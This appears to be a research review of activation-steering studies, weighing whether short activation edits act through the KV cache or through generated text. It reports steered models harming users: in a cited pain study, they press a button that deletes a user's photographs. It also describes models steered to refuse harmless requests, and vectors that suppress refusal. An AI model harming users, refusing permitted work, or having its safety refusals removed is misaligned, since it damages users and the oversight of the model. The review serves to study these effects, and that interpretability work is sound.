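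Berg and Kaiser acknowledge that treating valence as a single direction is a simplification. *Negative Before Positive* reports that open models process bad news in early layers and good news mainly in middle to late ones. If this holds generally, adding and subtracting the same vector at the middle layer may not have opposite effects. Pain also seems to be separate, as Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a pain direction from 25 models and found it nearly orthogonal to both fear and negative valence.

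### No descriptions needed

The altered cache might work by changing how the model reads the descriptions, so that a neutral room seems cosier in retrospect. To test this, Berg and Kaiser removed the descriptions. Each visit then consisted only of the statement that the model was in the zone, followed by an empty reply. They applied steering over those few tokens for one zone.

The slope was still positive in every model, and in all but Gemma it exceeded the slopes for all 24 random directions. Qwen3-32B passed this test even though its effect with full descriptions wasn't robust, so in that model the descriptions may dilute the effect or add noise.

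A changed interpretation of a passage therefore can't be the whole explanation. A simpler one is that the altered entries at the zone's name make the name itself look good or bad to the model. The final question repeats both names, and when the model processes them, it can attend to the altered entries at their earlier occurrences. That would be enough to make it favour one name. This is still a guess, because no experiment in the paper separates the entries at the name from those at the surrounding words. Restoring the unsteered entries at the name only would be an easy way to test it.

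### When someone else visits the zone

If the cache records only that a place is good or bad, it shouldn't matter who was there. Berg and Kaiser tested this by having a person, Maya, visit the zones. They kept the text fixed and steered only over passages about either the model's visits or Maya's. The model then chose a zone for itself. In a mixed version, the model and Maya both visited zones in one conversation, and the model also had to predict the choice of either Maya or a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone.

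If the model had a record of its own state, steering its visits should affect its own choice more than steering Maya's visits does, and steering Maya's visits should mainly affect the prediction for Maya. Berg and Kaiser found instead that choice followed the valence attached to a zone, largely regardless of whose visit they had steered.

This favours the idea that steering attaches something like a good or bad mark to the zone. The idea fits with *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which describes representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that encode the broad concept of an emotion and track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in a conversation. Such a representation can be active because a character is afraid, without being a state of the model in any further sense. The passages used to build the valence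 vector are also about human situations, such as a medical scan that turns out to be harmless, so there was little reason to expect the vector to single out the model.

Still, the test isn't decisive, and Berg and Kaiser call it incomplete. The vector is the same whoever the passage is about, and adding it directly may override the model's usual way of tracking whose feelings are involved. A model that does distinguish its own states from Maya's could therefore give the same result. None of this affects the separation of the text and cache routes, because a mark on the zone that survives only in the cache is a hidden-state effect, just as a remembered feeling would be.

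### How unnatural is a steered cache?

Without an intervention, the text determines the cache. The fixed-text design can therefore show that a model uses cache differences that an experimenter creates while keeping the text the same, but it can't show that comparable differences occur in ordinary use.

The states may nevertheless be close to ordinary ones. With six visits per zone, Berg and Kaiser still detected an effect in OLMo-2-32B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B after reducing the strength to one thirty-second of the full dose. For OLMo, the vector at that strength is about 1% of the typical size of the residual stream. An effect from such a small vector is hard to attribute to a general disruption of the model's processing.

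A single visit at full strength generally had a larger effect than six visits at one sixth the strength. If the effect were proportional to strength and added up over visits, the two would be equal. So either strong steering has a disproportionately large effect, or repeated visits add less and less. In the first case, results at full strength would exaggerate what weaker, more natural variations in the cache can do.

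In the fixed-text design, the model reads mildly pleasant descriptions with a cache that may have been built under strongly unpleasant steering, and this mismatch could also cause strange behaviour. In the first design, text and cache come from the same steered run, so they match. The two designs agree closely, which suggests that the mismatch contributes little.

An experimenter could get more natural states by opening one run with a happy story and another with a sad one, followed by identical zone visits. The cached entries for the visits would then differ because of what the model had read. If the experimenter removed the story's own entries before asking the question, any difference in the choice would have to come through the entries for the visits. This is similar to the transplants over rows of dots, but with a preference instead of a fact. As a different check, Berg and Kaiser suggest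 swapping the concepts active at the visits for pleasant or unpleasant ones, using a recent method for finding concepts that a model can put into words.

### Keys in one model, values in another

For three models, Berg and Kaiser divided the hidden-state effect further. They steered a single visit, then built two mixed caches, one with steered keys and unsteered values and the other with unsteered keys and steered values.

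Keys accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and values for most of it in Qwen3-14B, while both contributed in OLMo-2-32B. This split isn't a fixed property of each model, because Pustovit changed the style of code in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B by editing only cached values. The split may depend on what is stored and how the experimenter puts it there.

The Llama result also suggests an alternative explanation, since keys determine how much later positions attend to the visit. The unsteered descriptions were mildly pleasant on average, so positive steering might make a zone more attractive only by making the model attend more to its descriptions. The vector would then direct attention without storing any valence. However, Llama also showed the effect with empty replies, which counts against this explanation because there was no pleasant text to attend to. More attention to a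 zone could still make its name more likely, but the question about which zone to avoid makes that a poor explanation of the preference.

### Both routes grow during training

The Allen Institute has published OLMo-2-32B at several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could check when the model's choices start to depend on valence. The base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The last stage uses reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

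The final model wrote 80 steered transcripts. Each of the four versions then replayed them with and without steering, using the same vector. Because all four replayed the same text, differences in writing ability couldn't affect the comparison.

Both effects were small in the base model, larger after supervised fine-tuning, and much larger after DPO. The last stage made little difference. The valence vector hardly changed during training, with a cosine similarity above 0.995 between the base model's vector and the final model's. Computing a separate vector for each stage gave essentially the same results. Berg and Kaiser conclude that DPO connects an existing representation of valence to the model's choices.

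That is plausible, but the growth of the token route complicates it. The base model hardly favoured a pleasant zone even when one zone was openly described as delightful and the other as terrifying. It surely represents the difference, but it may not treat the final question as a request to choose, in which case neither route could reveal a preference.

The increase between supervised fine-tuning and DPO is stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned model has already learned to follow instructions. But preference training might make a model more decisive in general, which would increase the magnitude of all its log-odds. One could test this by asking every version an unrelated question with two possible answers, such as which zone contained a fountain, and checking whether the effect of the text grows by a similar factor. If it did, DPO would have made the model more decisive without creating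 a special link to valence. The comparison also covers only one family of models.

### Choosing to switch the steering off

In their last experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B control over its own steering. They told the model that they were applying an undocumented "adjustment" to its processing, and steered it for two turns. Then, over eight rounds, they offered it one tool that applied the adjustment and another that cleared it. From the second round on, steering was on unless the model changed it. They ran 200 conversations per condition.

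The model cleared the steering on about 35% of turns at a dose of −1 and 21% at −0.5, compared with 4 to 5% at positive doses and 7% for random directions. It rarely chose positive steering for itself. In the first round, it did so in 13.5% of conversations after full positive exposure, not detectably more than the 10% in conversations without steering.

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the cache. When the model calls the tool, it could be responding to the text it has written, to its cache or to the vector, which is still active. The vector is the biggest problem, because a negative vector might directly make words such as "reset" more likely, even if clearing the steering serves no purpose for the model. In a published example, OLMo denies having any experience, says it is "reset and ready to assist", and calls the tool in the same reply.

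In the companion study on pain, Tagliabue and colleagues gave steered Qwen 2.5 models a button that promised relief, and the models pressed it even when doing so harmed the user. But according to UA.News' *Signal resembling pain found in 25 AI models*, which summarises an article in Fortune, the steered 32-billion-parameter model chose to delete a user's photographs in 75% of cases even when the button promised no relief. It never did so without steering, and did so in 13% of cases with a random vector. Pressing the button is therefore weak evidence that a model is seeking relief. UA.News adds that the researchers found no reliable evidence that the models were specifically trying to get rid of the signal. The title of the paper's first version included the claim that models "act to relieve" self-directed harm, which a later version changed to "act on it".

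On welfare, Berg and Kaiser argue only that the models meet several of the behavioural criteria researchers use to identify good and bad states in animals. They say explicitly that their results do not establish that the models experience anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, points out that some coverage took the pain study as evidence that models feel pain, although that study makes no claim about conscious experience either.

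### From zone names to open-ended text

The zone names mean nothing, so little else would make the model prefer one of them. This makes the experiment sensitive, because even a small shift can decide the outcome. The same shift may have no visible effect when the model strongly favors one option. In the experiment where Qwen3-4B picked a number, the median gap between two candidate answers was 19.8 nats, which a shift of 1.75 nats would barely change. Berg and Kaiser suggest repeating the fixed-text design with choices between real tasks, which would show whether a trace in the cache can still affect the choice when the model has other reasons to prefer a task.

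The readout in these experiments also ends after a few tokens, because the model only has to give a name. When the question directly follows a steered visit, as in the published negative session, the nearest altered cache entries are only a few dozen tokens away. The experiments therefore measure how much a preference depends on the cache at one decision shortly after steering ends. They don't show whether the same entries would still matter several hundred tokens into a freely written reply.

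## Why does a brief intervention keep shaping a long response?

Steering can change a long response even if it ends before the model writes the first word. In a method they call Prefix Steering, Zhu and Zhu steer only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the first few of the response. In one of their examples, a user asks how to synthesise a dangerous drug. With the last prompt token steered, the model writes "Sorry" and goes on to refuse.

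Zhu and Zhu suggest two explanations and say that their experiments can't distinguish between them. The edit may create a lasting internal state that governs the later text (the hidden-state route), or it may change the first tokens, which then act as context for everything after them (the token route). The example fits the token route well, since an unmodified model that has just written "Sorry" will probably refuse too, but other behaviours are harder to explain this way.

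### One to five steered tokens

The experiments cover four models (Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion) and five tasks. In three tasks, steering should make the model refuse harmful requests, sound positive or be polite, and in the other two, present the final answer to a maths problem in a certain format. Zhu and Zhu build each steering vector from the difference between mean activations at the last prompt token. They either add the vector to the activation or use COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the activation's length.

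They compare steering one token, five tokens and the whole response. Using 50 tuning examples, they choose the layer and strength that give the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score. That score is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, or on the maths problems themselves.

Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control that full steering did, and usually reduced accuracy less. Full steering gave more control in some settings. In OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, with some loss of capability.

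A brief edit can still be a large one. The added vectors ranged from 0.01 to 10 times the typical length of an activation, and in the comparison of different durations, the strength was set separately for each duration. Strong steering on one token may therefore be substituting for weak steering over hundreds of tokens.

### A format that appears after the reasoning

The model settles on a refusal at the start of a response, but it writes the final line of a maths solution at the end. Zhu and Zhu test steering of this final line on 400 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The line must give the answer after the words "The answer is", either in a typeset box or in plain text. They build the steering vector by comparing the same problems with and without the formatting instruction, so steering has to replace an instruction that isn't in the prompt.

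Short prefixes still influenced the format of the last line. Steering worked better than a written instruction for getting plain-text answers, while the instruction worked well for boxed ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so plain text requires them to override that tendency.

This result makes a lasting state more plausible, but the effect could still be carried by the tokens. The model might mention the format early in its reasoning, or use a plainer notation throughout, and an unmodified model given that text might also avoid the box.

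### What the attention theorem assumes

Zhu and Zhu also prove that steering an existing token can have the same effect on an attention head's output as adding a token to the prompt. Suppose the last prompt token has an unnormalised attention weight of 3, and an added token would have a weight of 1. To have the same effect as both, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value one quarter of the way from its original value to the added token's.

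One displacement r can achieve both:

r = aₚ/(aₜ + aₚ) × (hₚ − hₜ) + c × z

Here hₜ and hₚ are the residual-stream vectors of the existing and added tokens, and aₜ and aₚ are their weights. The first term moves the value by the right amount. The vector z changes the token's attention score without changing its value, and the number c makes the new weight equal to aₜ + aₚ. The theorem assumes that such a z exists, which is a mild assumption because a head's values usually have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so many directions don't affect the values.

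The other assumptions are stronger. The theorem covers one head in one layer, holds every other token's state fixed, and leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. The displacement depends on the query of the position that reads the steered token, and later positions have different queries. The match still holds for a different query only if the change in query has no component along one or two specific directions. Otherwise there can be an error, with a bound proportional to that component. With several heads, there may be no displacement that works for all of them.

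The vectors in the behavioural experiments don't come from this formula either. In OLMo 3 7B, the safety vector had a positive cosine similarity with the constructed displacement, but Zhu and Zhu describe the alignment as only partial.

The theorem therefore shows that an altered cache entry could act somewhat like an extra word in the prompt. That makes a lasting state possible, but even an ordinary prompt can affect later text in two ways. The model can keep reading an instruction from the cache, and it can also follow the text it wrote under that instruction.

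### Replaying 789 steered answers

A different method, *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), provides the most direct test of what such edits leave in the cache. *VERS* steers a reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, to spend less time rechecking its work. The model often starts a paragraph of reasoning with a word such as "Wait" and then goes over a result again. *VERS* adds a vector at paragraph breaks to make the model move on to the next step.

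Vitenko builds the vector with one network that describes an activation in words and another that turns a description back into an activation. He edits the end of each description so that it predicts a further step of the solution instead of a doubt, then takes the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. The final vector averages these differences over 35 places in one solution. VERS adds it about 70% of the way through the layers, scaled to the length of the activation it modifies. On the full GSM8K test, this shortened responses by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

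Vitenko worried that the edits might build up in the cache and damage the model, and that shorter answers would only be a sign of this damage. In an early test with about 36 steered breaks per answer, he found no such decline. Among the 31st to 50th paragraphs, 46.8% began with a doubt without steering, compared with none with steering. The steered text also became less repetitive as the answers went on. But VERS adds the vector again at every break, so the test doesn't show how long the effect of a single edit lasts.

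He then replayed 789 steered answers, with 1.93 million tokens in total, once with steering at the original breaks and once without it. For every token, Vitenko divided its probability in the steered replay by its probability in the unsteered one:

| Tokens | Median ratio | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly after a steered break (about 1%) | 793 | not given |
| All others | 1.00 | 99.1% between 0.8 and 1.2 |

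Only 30 of the roughly 1.9 million other tokens had a ratio above 10.

Directly after a break, the vector acts on the prediction in the same step, so the ratio of 793 mostly reflects its immediate effect. For all other tokens, the replay measures a hidden-state effect on the probability of each written token in steered texts. This effect was tiny for most tokens. It appears that VERS strongly changes how a paragraph begins, and that the model then continues much as an unmodified model would after the same words.

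Another of Vitenko's experiments supports this reading. He prevented the model from starting a paragraph with words such as "Wait" or "But" at the breaks where VERS would steer. This ban changes only which tokens the model can draw, so it can affect the cache only through the text. On 400 maths problems, the ban shortened responses by 24.8%, compared with 32.2% for steering at full strength. An intervention that works only through tokens achieved about three quarters of the reduction. The remaining quarter doesn't necessarily come from the cache, because steering also changes which of the permitted words the model chooses.

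### What a ratio near one can hide

The replay does not rule out a cache effect on the answer as a whole. If 99.1% of the ratios lie between 0.8 and 1.2, about 17,000 lie outside that range, or 22 per answer, which is close to the number of steered breaks per answer in this test. A different word at any of these places could change the rest of the answer.

Ratios near 1 can also compound over a long answer. The answers average about 2,450 tokens. If every ratio were 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, the altered cache would make a whole answer about 18,000 times more likely. If the ratios were instead scattered evenly around 1, they would mostly cancel. Summing the log ratios within each answer could distinguish these cases, which the median can't do.

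Many tokens in a maths solution are also nearly certain whatever the cache contains. If a token has a probability of 0.99 without steering, its ratio can't be higher than about 1.01. Pooling such tokens with uncertain ones pulls the typical ratio close to 1, even if the cache matters at the few places where several tokens are plausible. Reporting the ratios separately for uncertain tokens would help reveal such an effect.

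Vitenko measured probabilities along existing answers and did not let the model continue from a clean cache. Running VERS with a clean cache after every token would test this. If responses were still 45.8% shorter on GSM8K, the altered cache entries would not be needed to shorten them.

### Signs that repeated edits do more damage

Vitenko cites contrary evidence from *Prompt-Activation Duality* by Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026). According to his summary, editing the state at every token makes the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation, and the edits can add up because they stay in the cache. Incoherence alone doesn't establish that explanation, though, because odd text can also make the text that follows it more odd.

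Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, vary the share of tokens that they steer. They also write that the disturbance accumulates along the sequence. In one experiment, they steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions, choosing the steered tokens at random. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text more surprising. Its logarithm is the average surprise per token, so one can convert the increases into nats:

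| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | Extra surprise per token, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 25.6 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 41.2 | 0.58 |

The extra surprise grows roughly in proportion to the share of steered tokens. It should grow faster than that if each edit amplifies the damage from the others, but the reported uncertainties (2.4 to 6.8 points of perplexity) are too large to rule out such amplification. A proportional rise could occur whether the damage stays at the steered token or reaches later tokens through the cache. Measuring surprise at each position in the response, with and without a clean cache, would better distinguish these two cases.

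The number of altered positions can't be the only cause of the damage. With about 80% of tokens steered, perplexity was 26.5 when Eshraghi and colleagues steered mainly where the response was drifting from the target, and 39.9 when they selected tokens at random. With the targeted method, steering about half of the tokens still produced 89 to 92% of the full effect when the aim was to make the text fearful or sad.

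### Steering as memory

If a brief edit leaves a lasting state, a steering vector might work as a kind of memory. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tests this with Qwen3.5 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. In one conversation, a user says something like "I can't stand jazz music". Jumle stores the resulting change in the activations and adds it back in a later conversation on a similar subject, without the original sentence.

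Facts mostly failed to carry over. At best, the models correctly used a fact stored as a vector, such as the name of the user's dog, in 15% of replies, compared with 96 to 98% when the fact was in the prompt. With the vector at twice its original strength, a typical reply to a question about the dog's name just repeated "Pepper". General inclinations, such as being vegetarian, carried over somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the stored vector moved the 2-billion-parameter model's recommendations 0.20 towards the user's taste, while the original sentence moved them 0.72.

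With the stored vector at double strength, a strict judge model rated 61% of the smaller model's replies on these inclinations as incoherent, compared with 14% without the vector. According to a majority of three judges from other model families, the doubled vector still improved the recommendations by 0.36.

The content of the memory also depended on how Jumle built the vector. When he subtracted the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan", the vector steered replies away from jazz. When he subtracted activations from a run with no statement about jazz, it steered them towards jazz, because the vector carried the topic more strongly than the dislike. Zhu and Zhu's formatting vectors also come from comparing a prompt that contains an instruction with one that doesn't, so they might promote phrases from the instruction, such as "The answer is", as well as the requested format.

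These failures are weak evidence against a lasting state in Prefix Steering, because Jumle adds the same vector at every position where the subject matches, whether or not it is relevant to the next word. Prefix Steering leaves altered entries at one position, and later positions can read them when they become relevant. In a separate test, Jumle examined how models retrieve a dog's name from the prompt. Copying only the state at the name from another run changed the answer to the other dog's name, while copying the state at the word "dog" in the question had no effect, so the model retrieved the name from where the user had stated it.

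Jumle's results also don't show that cached edits accumulate. He steers three layers near the end of the network, so the edits can alter keys and values in few or no later layers. The repeated "Pepper" more likely comes from the vector directly influencing each prediction, helped by the repetition already in the text.

### Do the studies disagree?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Size of the edit | Positions steered | Depth | Outcome |
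| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and Zhu | chosen for each task, up to ten times a typical activation | one or five at the start | chosen for each task | behaviour over the response |
| Vitenko | as long as the activation | paragraph breaks, about 1% in the replay | about 70% | probability of each written token |
| Eshraghi and colleagues | fixed for each model and target | 20 to 100% | one middle layer | behaviour and fluency |
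| Jumle | 0.5 to 3 times the stored change | all positions with a matching subject | three layers near the end | use of the memory, coherence |

The share of steered positions may explain most of the apparent disagreement. Many weak edits can together have the same effect on later positions as one strong edit. Under Zhu and Zhu's rule, steering 128 equally weighted positions at a strength of 0.1 each adds as much to the attention output as steering just one of them at 12.8. The rule is exact only if the edits leave the attention weights unchanged, but in OLMo 3 7B it predicted which of the tested strengths would match best.

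By the same rule, a full-length edit at 1% of positions adds about as much as an edit of 1% of that length at every position. So although VERS makes strong local edits, they may only very weakly steer anything that reads the cache evenly. Editing every token at full strength would have a hundred times the effect, so we can infer little from Vitenko's result about the conversations Kang and colleagues describe.

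The size of the cache effect also depends on which outcome is measured. There is no reason for most words in a maths solution to depend on what the model stored at a paragraph break. In Berg and Kaiser's valence experiments, by contrast, the final question is directly about the steered passages, and in one session the altered cache multiplied the odds of the answer by almost six. A single such question among thousands of ordinary tokens would barely change the median ratio, so the median can miss a large cache effect on the one word that a researcher cares about.

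Depth could also contribute. Vitenko's edits affect only about the last 30% of the layers, and Pustovit's edits to cached values had little or no effect late in the network. These studies are very different, so a better test would vary only the depth and keep the vector and positions the same.

For Prefix Steering, these considerations favour the token route when the first words largely determine the behaviour, as in a refusal. To influence the end of a response directly, one altered position among hundreds would need to attract unusually strong attention or receive a very strong edit. The formatting result is less clear. The last line could be one of the few places where the model attends to the end of the prompt, because formatting instructions normally appear there.

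### A replay run for Prefix Steering

Steering only the last prompt token makes the two explanations fairly easy to separate. Zhu and Zhu use greedy decoding, so each prompt has one steered and one unsteered response. A researcher could start by finding the first token where the two responses differ, which requires no new responses. If both begin with the same token, any later difference must have started in the cache, apart from rounding errors.

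The next step is to combine each first token with each version of the cache and let the model continue without further steering. The two explanations predict different results:

| First token | Cache for the prompt | Prediction if the first token carries the effect | Prediction if a lasting state carries it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| steered | altered | full effect | full effect |
| steered | clean | full effect | no effect |
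| unsteered | altered | no effect | full effect |
| unsteered | clean | no effect | no effect |

The second row is equivalent to giving an unmodified model the prompt followed by "Sorry". Zhu and Zhu already have the first and last rows, which are ordinary runs, so 400 prompts would need only 800 new responses per model and task. If the first token is the same in both runs, the second row matches the fourth and the first matches the third. Those prompts should stay in the average to avoid post-treatment bias.

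An effect in the third row would show that the altered cache matters after the first token, but not for how long. To measure that, the researcher should repeat the comparison after fixing the first 5, 20, 100 and 500 tokens, each time replaying them with a clean or altered cache before the model continues. If the effect depends on the altered cache at 5 tokens but not at 100, the steered text is enough to sustain it by then. If the effect still depends on the altered cache at 500 tokens, the lasting-state explanation is much stronger.

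For the formatting tasks, the researcher could remove the final-answer line from each response, replay the remaining text with both caches, and add the words "The answer is". The researcher would then measure the log-odds that the model starts a boxed answer rather than a plain-text one. Responses without a final-answer line should stay in the comparison, with the same words added at the end. For the refusal task, the judge should rate only what the model writes after the fixed tokens.

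The run also needs a random vector of the same norm as a control. Measuring MMLU-Pro accuracy in the same four conditions would show whether the accuracy loss comes through the text or the cache. If using the clean cache preserved the steering effect and restored the lost accuracy, it would be better to steer only the choice of the first token and store the unsteered cache entries.

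## What does the separation mean for locating where a long response is controlled?

To steer a long response, researchers have to choose which parts of the model to change. Most earlier methods base this choice on one or a few output tokens. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur et al., 2026) uses whole responses instead. Its method, Generative Causal Mediation (GCM), ranks attention heads by how much each one changes the probability of a complete response. This ranking can identify heads that are useful to steer, but it doesn't show whether a head affects the response only by changing its first few words or keeps influencing it throughout.

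### Ranking heads with whole responses

GCM starts with pairs of nearly identical prompts. For example, both ask "What is truth?", but the original prompt tells the model to respond in prose and the contrasting prompt in verse. The model answers each prompt under greedy decoding, and the researchers save both responses, which are about 128 tokens long.

They then run the model on the original prompt, but replace the output of one attention head with the output it had on the contrasting prompt. With this head patched, they compute the probability of each saved response:

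score = log P(contrasting response | original prompt, head patched) − log P(original response | original prompt, head patched)

A high score means that patching this head makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched model's value, but that value is the same for every head, so omitting it doesn't change the ranking. After scoring every head on 50 pairs, the researchers steer the top few percent together.

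Exact patching is expensive because every head needs its own runs. In a model with 1,600 heads, scoring two responses for each of 50 pairs takes 160,000 forward passes. Attribution patching replaces this with a linear approximation. It computes how steeply the difference in log-probabilities changes with each head's output, then multiplies this gradient by the change in output:

approximate effect = gradient × (output on contrasting prompt − output on original prompt)

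This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per pair to cover all the heads. (The paper's formula reverses the two outputs, presumably a misprint, since that would flip the sign of every effect.) Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also test a knockout version, which sets each head's output to zero and doesn't use the contrasting prompt.

They steer in three ways. The first adds the difference between a head's mean outputs on the two kinds of prompt, the second overwrites the head's output with a scaled mean from the contrasting prompts, and the third, ReFT, trains a small edit on examples of the desired responses. They apply all three only at prompt positions. As with Prefix Steering, the interventions can therefore affect the second and later tokens of the response only through the text generated so far or the prompt's altered cache.

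### Where probes do better

The three tasks are to make a model refuse a harmless request, criticise a haiku the user loves, and answer in verse. The models are Qwen1.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B. In each case, the researchers vary the share of steered heads from 1 to 100% and the steering strength from 1 to 10. A response counts as a success only if another language model gives it top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

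One baseline trains a linear probe on each head to tell the two kinds of response apart and picks the heads with the most accurate probes. The other picks heads at random. In the paper's first version, the average success rate over all the settings was 40% for both activation patching and attribution patching, 34% for probes, 27% for random heads and 26% for knockouts. An earlier workshop paper, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, reported that all three variants tested there beat the baselines.

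The abstract describes GCM as consistently better than probes, but probes won outright in 5 of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method:

| Model and task | Steering method | Probes | Best GCM variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, verse | mean | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| SOLAR, verse | mean | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| SOLAR, criticism | mean | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| OLMo, refusal | ReFT | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| OLMo, refusal | difference in means | 0.58 | 0.55 |

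GCM did best with difference-in-means steering, where probes outperformed it only in the last of these cells, by a small margin. When the researchers chose the best settings and steered no more than 9% of heads this way, success was between 94% and 100% in eight of the nine model-task pairs and 64% in the other, refusal in SOLAR.

These figures come from the same prompts the researchers used to rank the heads and build the vectors. On other datasets, success fell to 10–30% for criticism, 40–80% for refusal, and 20–80% for verse. Criticism was also so easy to induce on the original prompts that steering a random 3% of heads could succeed every time. For some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a selected few, so good control doesn't by itself show that the behaviour is localised.

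Independent evidence suggests that a good probe can pick the wrong heads. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), some heads' outputs predicted a model's preference between answers with a correlation as high as 0.97, but intervening on the best predictors didn't consistently work better than intervening on random heads. In *CausalDetox* (2026), steering causally selected heads in a Llama model reduced toxicity by 23.3%, compared with 15.4% for heads chosen by probes, based on human ratings of 60 responses per method.

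### What the score of a fixed response measures

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the log-probability is a sum. The effect of a patch on this log-probability is therefore also a sum, with one term for each token:

effect on log P(response) = sum over t of [log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens, patch) − log P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)]

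Each term holds the earlier text fixed, so it is a controlled direct effect on the next token. The sum of the terms is the total effect on the log-probability of that exact string, including the effect through earlier tokens, because the string appears only if the model writes each of its tokens in turn. For example, if a patch makes the right opening word more likely, the first term includes that increase.

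What the sum does leave out is every other string that would express the same behaviour. Suppose a response has only two words, and both "O moon" and "O night" count as verse. The saved verse response is "O moon" and the saved prose response is "The answer". The table compares a head that changes only the opening word with a "steady" head that changes both words (the numbers are invented, and the model always starts with "O" or "The"):

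| Probability of | No patch | Opening head patched | Steady head patched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "O" as the first word | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "moon" after "O" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "night" after "O" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "answer" after "The" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "O moon" | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| "The answer" | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| either verse response | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Both heads have a GCM score of ln(0.16/0.48) = −1.10, up from −2.89 without a patch. They would tie in the ranking, even though the opening head raises the probability of verse by 0.24 and the steady head by only 0.08. Half of the steady head's effect on "O moon" comes from replacing one poetic word with another, which doesn't make the response more poetic.

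The same tie can occur in a response of realistic length. A head that raises the probability of the first token from 0.001 to 0.5 and does nothing else increases the log-probability of the response by 6.2 nats, as does a head that makes each of 128 tokens 5% more likely.

In the refusal task, the original prompt asks how to plant a flower, and the contrasting prompt asks how to plant a bomb. If the saved refusal, which replies to the contrasting prompt, mentions the bomb, a head that carries the word "bomb" could score well without making the model any more likely to refuse. The verse and haiku tasks avoid this problem because both prompts in a pair have the same subject.

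Computing a GCM score already produces the log-probability of every token, so researchers could report the terms by position with almost no extra computation. If a head affects only the first term, it can shape the rest of that response only through the first token. Patching a last-layer head at the prompt's positions always gives this result, because the change happens too late in the network to alter any cached entry.

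A head with effects spread over many positions is harder to interpret, because it may help maintain the verse or just favour the particular words in the saved response. In either case, the effects at later positions show what the head does when the experimenter supplies the earlier text, so they can't show whether the model would have continued in verse without it.

### Control through the opening words

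*COMPASS* (2026) selects heads for their effect on the first token. It identifies which opening tokens tend to precede correct answers to maths problems, then steers the heads that push the model towards those tokens. Steering only these heads consistently improved accuracy in three open models on several short-answer benchmarks. Chain-of-thought reasoning reached the same answers but used three to four times as many tokens.

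This resembles the experiment in which Sinii and colleagues got much of a steering vector's benefit by adding the word "To". The token route may not carry the whole benefit, because changing a head's output usually also alters cached entries in later layers. Still, a score based on one token was enough to find useful heads, so a high score on a whole response is weak evidence that a head acts throughout it.

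Which heads matter can also depend on how much the model writes before it answers. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Gemma-4-26B had to find the option that matched an example's abstract relation. Setting the outputs of the three most important heads to zero reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance. With the heads still set to zero, accuracy returned to 100% when the model could reason in writing first. The model needed those heads to answer immediately, but not when it could use its own text.

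A change in log-probability also doesn't guarantee that the model will write something different. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) tests this for refusals in Phi-4-mini, with people labelling 33 responses for each of six conditions. Without an intervention, all 33 responses were refusals. Intervening on five heads in one layer left 30 refusals, not a detectable change. In a comparison on the same prompts, intervening on ten heads across several layers turned 11 of 15 refusals into other responses.

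### Patching a steered refusal token by token

For long responses, GCM patches an unsteered model to look for places to steer, whereas *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) steers the model first and then traces which connections carry the effect. The paper studies vectors that induce or suppress refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, applied at every token.

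The analysis imposes the steered response on the model and, at each position, compares the most probable next token with and without steering. Where the two tokens differ, the measured outcome is the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered choice. Cheng and colleagues use gradients at ten increasing steering strengths to approximate how much each connection between components contributes to this difference, then average the contributions over positions and responses. They also do the reverse, imposing the unsteered response and measuring the shift away from steered behaviour.

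About 8 to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced performance by only 8.83%, which suggests that steering affects the information attention retrieves more than the positions it retrieves from.

The analysis leaves out positions where the steered and unsteered models prefer the same next token. The ranking is therefore based only on positions where the steered text isn't enough to make the unsteered model choose the same token as the steered one. The resulting circuit describes how steering changes those choices, not how the text sustains the refusal between them.

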